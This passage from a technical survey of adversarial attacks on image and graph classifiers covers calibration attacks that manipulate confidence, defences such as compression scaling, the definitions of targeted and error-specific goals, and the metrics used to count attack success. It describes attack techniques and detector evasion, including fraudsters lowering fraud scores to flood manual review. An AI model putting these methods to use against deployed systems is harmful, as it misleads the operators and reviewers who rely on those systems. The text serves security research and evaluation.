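In theory, maximum miscalibration could raise ECE to $1 - q/K$ for a model with accuracy $q$ and $K$ labels, or 0.991 for this ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. Their underconfidence objective probably contributes too, because it is zero whenever the top two labels tie. The attack therefore stops at probabilities such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, …) instead of continuing towards 1/100 for every label.

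They also found that lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For ResNet-50 images near 0.90, a ten-point decrease took 8.5 queries on average and a ten-point increase took 36.5. The softmax scale explains part of this difference. With two labels, going from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the gap between the logits by 0.8, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 changes it by 2.4.

*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports the opposite, that overconfidence is easier to cause. But its overconfidence attack is ordinary PGD, which is allowed to change the predicted label. Each new confident mistake both lowers accuracy and raises confidence, so the two results are not directly comparable.

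### What the defences protected

Calibration attacks can be hard to detect. The detector SpectralDefense perfectly separated ordinary gradient-free attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean images, scoring 100 where guessing gives 50. It scored 70.5 on the underconfidence version and 52.3 on the overconfidence version. On traffic signs, it scored 94.8 and 99.0 against calibration attacks built with PGD, so the difficulty depends on the data and the method.

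Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against maximum miscalibration on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling (dividing the logits by a fitted constant) | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Adversarial training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
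| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Three leading RobustBench models | 0.622–0.690 | 0.137–0.190 | 0.209–0.248 |

Compression scaling squeezes low confidence scores into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier is rarely unsure. This corrects the average confidence, but if the scores keep their order, a wrong answer that the attacker moved to the top of the ranking stays there. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) argues more generally that order-preserving rescaling can't repair a bad ranking. Compression scaling also raises the scores of cases that were doubtful before any attack and should be referred to a person.

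Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training helps. Galil and El-Yaniv found no significant gain, although adversarial training halved the AURC in their test at a budget of 0.0005. They tested only one adversarially trained network, taken from a paper on using adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates. They measure the range of uncertainty an attacker can produce by perturbing an image, and report that tests on 23 RobustBench models support their theory.

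The theory is for two labels, where uncertainty is greatest at the decision boundary. A network that keeps images from reaching the boundary therefore also keeps them from reaching maximum uncertainty. They also prove that adversarial training makes a network less confident to begin with. If inputs like $x$ belong to a class with probability $z$, and an attacker can shift the network's output by β, the best output is

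$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z-1)$$

With $z = 0.9$ and β = 0.2 this is 0.74. An attacker who wants high confidence must then raise it further. But with a 0.90 threshold, the case goes to a person even without an attack, so the defence causes some of the flooding it is meant to prevent. This agrees with the high ECE of the RobustBench models before any attack.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) warns that a network can get worse at ranking its answers by uncertainty as its robust accuracy improves, so more of the answers the system accepts may be wrong. The paper proposes training that also keeps the network's confidence stable under attack.

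### Is it a step towards misclassification?

The 2015 ordering is right in the sense that any perturbation that changes the label of an image classified with a confidence above 0.5 can be scaled down to one that keeps the label but sends the case to a reviewer. The network's probabilities change continuously as the perturbation shrinks to zero, so at some point the original label ties with another, and neither can then exceed 0.5. With a slightly smaller perturbation, the image keeps its original label at a confidence of about 0.5 or less.

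The argument covers only lowering confidence to 0.5. To push confidence close to 1/100 on a 100-label network, the attacker has to find an input for which all the labels have nearly equal probability, and that input may be farther from the original than the nearest misclassified one.

The earlier underconfidence attack is also less reliable when changes come in whole units. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, attacked graph neural networks, which classify items by their connections, such as bank accounts linked by transactions. A fraudster could add transactions that lower their fraud score from 99% to 60% without changing the label, which delays the response and adds to the cost of manual review. But transactions can only be added whole, and a single new one may flip the label. A direct adaptation of the earlier attack succeeded in only 76 of 100 attempts. Dang and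 colleagues' version aims for equal probabilities on all labels, avoids links likely to flip the label, and restores the label if it does flip. It succeeded in all 100 attempts and lowered confidence by 0.36 on average. Random changes to the links also succeeded in all 100 and lowered it by 0.24, so much of the drop did not depend on choosing links carefully.

They also claim to prove that more accurate models are more vulnerable in both directions. This holds for underconfidence, because a model that is usually right has more confidence to lose. But for overconfidence, their formula gives an ECE of 0.89 for a 100-label model with 90% accuracy. As ECE is usually measured, such a model would score only 0.10 even if it were always fully confident. Their own overconfidence attacks left ECE between 0.018 and 0.088.

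Raising a model's confidence in a wrong answer is a separate goal from causing misclassification, because the model has already made the mistake and the attack moves the image away from the decision boundary. Combining the two goals can also weaken the attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) found that attacks aimed only at uncertainty shifted it more effectively than attacks that also tried to cause errors.

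Confidence attacks need their own tests, because an image that keeps its label at a confidence of 0.51 still counts towards robust accuracy. A network with perfect robust accuracy could still send every case to a reviewer because its confidence is too low.

The attacker may even be the system's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* shows that an operator can raise a model's uncertainty for chosen groups of users and so deny them a decision, while keeping overall performance strong. It proposes checking the reported confidence scores to verify that the model abstains only when it is really unsure.

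## 2017–2026: how papers named goals and counted success

Since 2006, security researchers had called an attack "targeted" when the attacker cared about particular inputs. By 2017, many papers on deep networks used the word for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label. That year, researchers who worked in both fields tried to separate the two meanings.

### A second axis

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, studied attackers who tamper with training data. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on classifiers with two labels. To cover classifiers with more labels, the researchers kept the existing axis, attack specificity, and added error specificity, which is either specific (one chosen wrong class) or generic (any wrong class).

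Melis, Demontis and colleagues used the same pair of terms for altered inputs in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), and *Wild Patterns* put both axes into a general scheme a few months later. Each of the three groups explains in a footnote that it does not follow an earlier paper's use of "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors, because that use causes confusion with the terms' older meaning.

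Attacks on a face-recognition camera show that the two axes are independent. The top row follows the examples of Melis and colleagues, and the bottom row is invented:

| | Any wrong name will do (error-generic) | One chosen wrong name (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular people (targeted) | A wanted man wants the camera not to recognise him | An intruder wants the camera to take her for the director |
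| Anyone (indiscriminate) | A saboteur wants the camera to misname whoever walks past | A saboteur wants the camera to take everyone for the director |

The 2006 vocabulary calls the top row targeted, and deep-network papers call the right-hand column targeted.

### Writing both goals as one formula

Melis and colleagues attacked the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. An ImageNet network turns each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a set of simpler classifiers, one per known object, scores those numbers. For any class $k$, the attack uses the gap between that class's score and the best of the others:

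$$\Omega(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x)$$

For an error-generic attack, $k$ is the true class and the attacker makes Ω as small as the perturbation budget allows. For an error-specific attack, $k$ is the class the attacker wants, and the attacker makes Ω as large as possible. If the cat picture from the first section has scores of 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for ship, Ω starts at 1.26 for the error-generic attack. That attack succeeds once Ω falls below zero. For an attack aimed at "ship", Ω starts at −1.95 and has to rise above zero. When $k$ is the target class, Ω is Carlini and Wagner's margin with the sign reversed.

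The attack continues past the decision boundary until Ω stops changing, so it gives no smallest distance to report. Melis and colleagues instead measure how far recognition accuracy falls as the budget grows.

Muñoz-González and colleagues express the same choice through labels. Their attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data and measures the trained model's loss on a separate set of validation images. An error-generic attacker maximizes this loss. An error-specific attacker first changes the validation labels to the desired mistakes, then minimizes the loss.

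Suppose the attacker wants a digit classifier to read 8s as 3s. They relabel every 8 in the validation set as "3" and leave the other digits alone, so that the model still works normally on those. Relabelling every digit as "3" would make the attack indiscriminate. Relabelling a single image would make it targeted in both senses.

### Did the new words catch on?

The words seem to have been used mainly by the people who proposed them. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* and co-authored the other two papers. Elsewhere the deep-network usage prevailed. Carlini and colleagues used "targeted" for a chosen label in their 2019 testing guide, and Zhang and Li's 2019 survey, *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges*, used "targeted" and "non-targeted" for attacks. *The Attack Generator*, also from 2019, adopted the word "specificity" but used it for the attacker's choice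 of output, the opposite of its 2006 meaning.

One reason may be that the older axis, whether the attacker wants to attack particular inputs or any input, was irrelevant to most deep-network papers. Their attackers try to fool a classifier on every image in a test set, and no image matters more than another, so "targeted" could only refer to the choice of wrong class. The older axis matters more in work on poisoning, as the two attacks on SpamBayes showed.

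### The four goals in later surveys

Later papers kept the names of the goals in Papernot and colleagues' scheme but changed what they meant. The 2018 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* lists all four goals and illustrates them with a stop sign. Its versions of confidence reduction and misclassification match the originals. In source/target misclassification, the classifier labels a particular stop sign "go".

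For the remaining goal, targeted misclassification, the survey's example is that "any input image" will be labeled "go". In Papernot and colleagues' speckle example, the attacker needed only one success, but the survey's attacker has to succeed on every image. Getting every image labeled "go" is at least as hard as getting one given stop sign labeled "go", yet the survey's chart still places source/target misclassification, the stop sign case, at the difficult end.

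Papers also define source/target misclassification differently. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, the attacker wants the output "for a specific input to be a particular target class". Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the model to misclassify "certain examples from a *source* class into a *target* class". Suppose an attack can make a model classify 40 of 100 photographs of stop signs as "go". An attacker who is given one of these photographs at random succeeds 40% of the time, while an attacker who can choose the photograph always succeeds by picking one of the 40.

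Because Carlini and colleagues use "source-target" and "targeted" interchangeably, they are left with only two main goals, any error and a chosen one.

Other papers renamed the second goal "random misclassification". The name is misleading because Goodfellow and colleagues' untargeted attack produced wrong labels that were far from random. A tester who took the name literally might also pick a wrong label at random and aim for it, which is a targeted attack.

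### The definitions in the NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI systems in January 2024 and finalised them in 2025 as *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). One of the stated aims is to standardise terms that research communities use differently.

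For evasion attacks, which alter inputs to a trained model, it defines two attacker goals. An attack is targeted if "the adversarial example's class is selected by the attacker", and untargeted if the model gives "any other incorrect class". It has no separate name for source/target misclassification. Its general description of evasion is changing the classification "to an arbitrary class of the attacker's choice", which, read strictly, covers only targeted attacks.

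A few pages away, Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" in its older, 2006 sense, defining a targeted poisoning attack as one that "changes the prediction on a small number of targeted samples". "Targeted poisoning attack" is the only glossary entry with "targeted" in its name, and "untargeted" has no entry, so a reader who looks up the word will find the meaning that doesn't apply to adversarial examples.

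The taxonomy doesn't list confidence reduction as a goal of evasion, although one of its real cases involves something close to it. A commercial detector of phishing pages sends the images it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping and blurring. The detector had neither recognised these pages as phishing nor passed them as safe, so whether the attackers succeeded depended on what the analysts decided. Neither "targeted" nor "untargeted" describes that outcome.

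Vassilev and colleagues class universal perturbations as functional attacks, which are optimised "for a set of data in a domain rather than per data point". That definition concerns how the attacker builds the perturbation, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also required it to fool the network on a specified share of images. A pattern computed from 10,000 photographs that fools a network on only 5% of new ones would still be a functional attack, but few researchers would call it universal. In work on language models, "universal" now usually describes a fixed piece of text that has the same effect whatever request it accompanies.

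### One attack, five scores

Papers that study the same attacker goal can count success differently. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack changes 900 of the labels. Of these, 760 were right and become wrong. The other 140 were already wrong, and 20 of them change to the true label by chance. The classifier is then right on 60 images, the 40 whose correct labels did not change and the 20 that the attack corrected.

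| What the tester counts | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong, among those right at first | 760 of 800 | 95% success |
| Labels that changed | 900 of 1,000 | 90% fooling ratio |
| Wrong answers after the attack | 940 of 1,000 | 94% error rate |
| Right answers after the attack | 60 of 1,000 | 6% robust accuracy |
| Answers that match a label chosen in advance | 80 of 1,000 | 8% targeted success |

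The error rate includes the mistakes that the classifier already made on 20% of the images before the attack, so the attack added 74 percentage points. The fooling ratio excludes the 60 wrong answers that the attack didn't change, but counts the 20 that it accidentally corrected as successes for the attacker.

The robust accuracy of 6% is also slightly too high. An attacker may leave an image unchanged, so any image the classifier already gets wrong should count as an error. If the attacker leaves the 200 misclassified images alone, only 40 correct answers remain and robust accuracy is 4%.

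What the 8% means depends on the number of labels. Suppose there are ten, and the tester has drawn a wrong label at random for each image. An untargeted attack that left 940 wrong answers, spread evenly over the wrong labels, would match the drawn label about 104 times by chance, so 8%, or 80 matches, is worse than chance. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, chance would account for about one match, and 80 would be strong evidence that the attack was steering the answers toward the drawn labels.

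A reader can calculate every row of the table from five counts: the 800 initially correct answers, the 760 that became wrong, the 140 wrong answers that changed, the 20 corrections and the 80 matches. Readers can't do this when a paper reports only one percentage.

### Which images count

Carlini and colleagues note that papers often, but not always, require the classifier to get the original image right. Leaving out the images it gets wrong separates the attack's effect from ordinary mistakes, but it can make a poor classifier look good. Suppose one classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right and an attack ruins 760 of those answers, while a second gets only 100 right and the attack ruins 90. The attack's success rate is 95% on the first and 90% on the second, so the second looks more robust, even though it is left with 10 right answers and the first with 40.

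In transfer experiments, researchers also choose whether to count attacks that fail on the surrogate network. Zhang and Li define the transfer rate as the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that also fool the victim. If an attack on 1,000 images fools the surrogate 600 times, and 300 of those altered images also fool the victim, the transfer rate is 50%. An attacker who needs to fool the victim with a given image would succeed only 30% of the time.

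### How the tester picks the target

A targeted success rate is an average over the target labels the tester chose, and transfer tests by Zhao and colleagues showed how much lower it can be for a hard target than for an easy one. Papers have used the labels the network ranks second and last, random labels, labels picked by hand for being unlike the true one, and, for images of digits, the next digit up. Testing defences only against random targets also causes problems, and it was a central issue in several disputes over defences.

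A tester who uses one target for all images must also decide whether to count images that already have that label. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images in ten equally common classes, the classifier labels 100 images "ship" before any attack, and a universal perturbation aimed at "ship" converts 300 of the rest. If the first 100 keep their label, the targeted success rate is 40% with them included and 33% without them. With 1,000 labels the difference almost disappears, so this choice matters more for CIFAR-10 than for ImageNet.

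### Failures and the average distance

Carlini and colleagues define one common measure of robustness as the average smallest distance to an adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' \in A_{x,y}} D(x, x')\right]$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two images, and $A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as successes for image $x$ with true label $y$. If the goal is any error, this set contains every input that doesn't get the label $y$; if the goal is a chosen label $t$, it contains every input that gets that label. The formula doesn't account for failed attacks, because some image with another label always exists if the attacker can change the original enough. A real attack can still fail to find one, and the tester then has to choose a distance to record.

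Take five images and an attack that gives up at a distance of 6, and suppose a defender retrains the network in between two tests:

| | Distance found for each image | Mean over successes | Mean with failures set to 6 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| After the defence | 1.5, 1.5, and three failures | 1.5 | 4.2 | More than 6 |

Every image was harder to attack after the defence, yet the mean change over successful attacks fell from 2.6 to 1.5, as if the defence had made the images easier to attack. The same effect made the weaker of Carlini and Wagner's objective functions appear to need smaller changes for harder targets. Counting each failure as a change equal to the cap gives the right order here, but the result depends on the cap the tester chose. The median does not depend on the cap as long as the attack succeeds on more than half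 of the images.

Success rates need to be reported with a perturbation budget for a similar reason. A larger budget still allows every smaller change, so a single ideal attack can't succeed less often as its budget grows. Zhang and Li nevertheless write that the success rate is generally "inversely proportional" to the size of the perturbation. They are probably comparing methods, since their example is the fast gradient sign method, which uses larger perturbations than iterative attacks and succeeds less often. Readers can learn little about either method from its success rate unless both used the same budget.

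### The true label or the predicted one

Zhang and Li define an adversarial example as an altered version of a correctly classified image that gets a wrong label. Their formula for robustness uses a different condition:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that } F(x)\,F(x+r) \le 0$$

This test works for a classifier with two labels whose output is positive for one and negative for the other. The product of the old and new outputs is zero or negative when the altered image reaches or crosses the boundary. Because the test never uses the true label, correcting a mistake counts the same as causing one. The general formula in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* also requires only that the new label differ from the network's earlier one.

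The two conditions give different average distances whenever the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose it classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and these are at an average distance of 0.5 from the nearest change of label, while the 200 it gets wrong are at an average of 0.3. The average over all images is 0.46 when distance is measured from the predicted label. It is 0.40 when distance is measured from the true label, because the misclassified images need no change and count as zero. Leaving out the misclassified images gives 0.50.

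In a targeted attack, the classifier may already give the original image the attacker's chosen label by mistake. The distance to that label is then zero, and the attacker appears to succeed without changing anything. Testers avoid this by starting from correctly classified images and never choosing the true label as the target.

### Answers the classifier refuses to give

Melis and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the robot's classifier gives no label when all its scores are negative. This outcome, which doesn't fit any of these counts, is meant to catch altered images that lie far from the training data.

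Suppose the classifier sees 100 altered images, gives 50 a wrong label, refuses to label 30 and gets 20 right. An error-generic attack has succeeded on 50% if the attacker needs a wrong label, and on 80% if the attacker only needs to prevent the right one. A refusal doesn't count as a success for an error-specific attack. For a security camera, 50% is the more useful figure, because a refusal may be enough to alert a guard. For a robot that has to fetch the right object, 80% is more useful, because the robot fails whether the classifier refuses or gives a wrong label.
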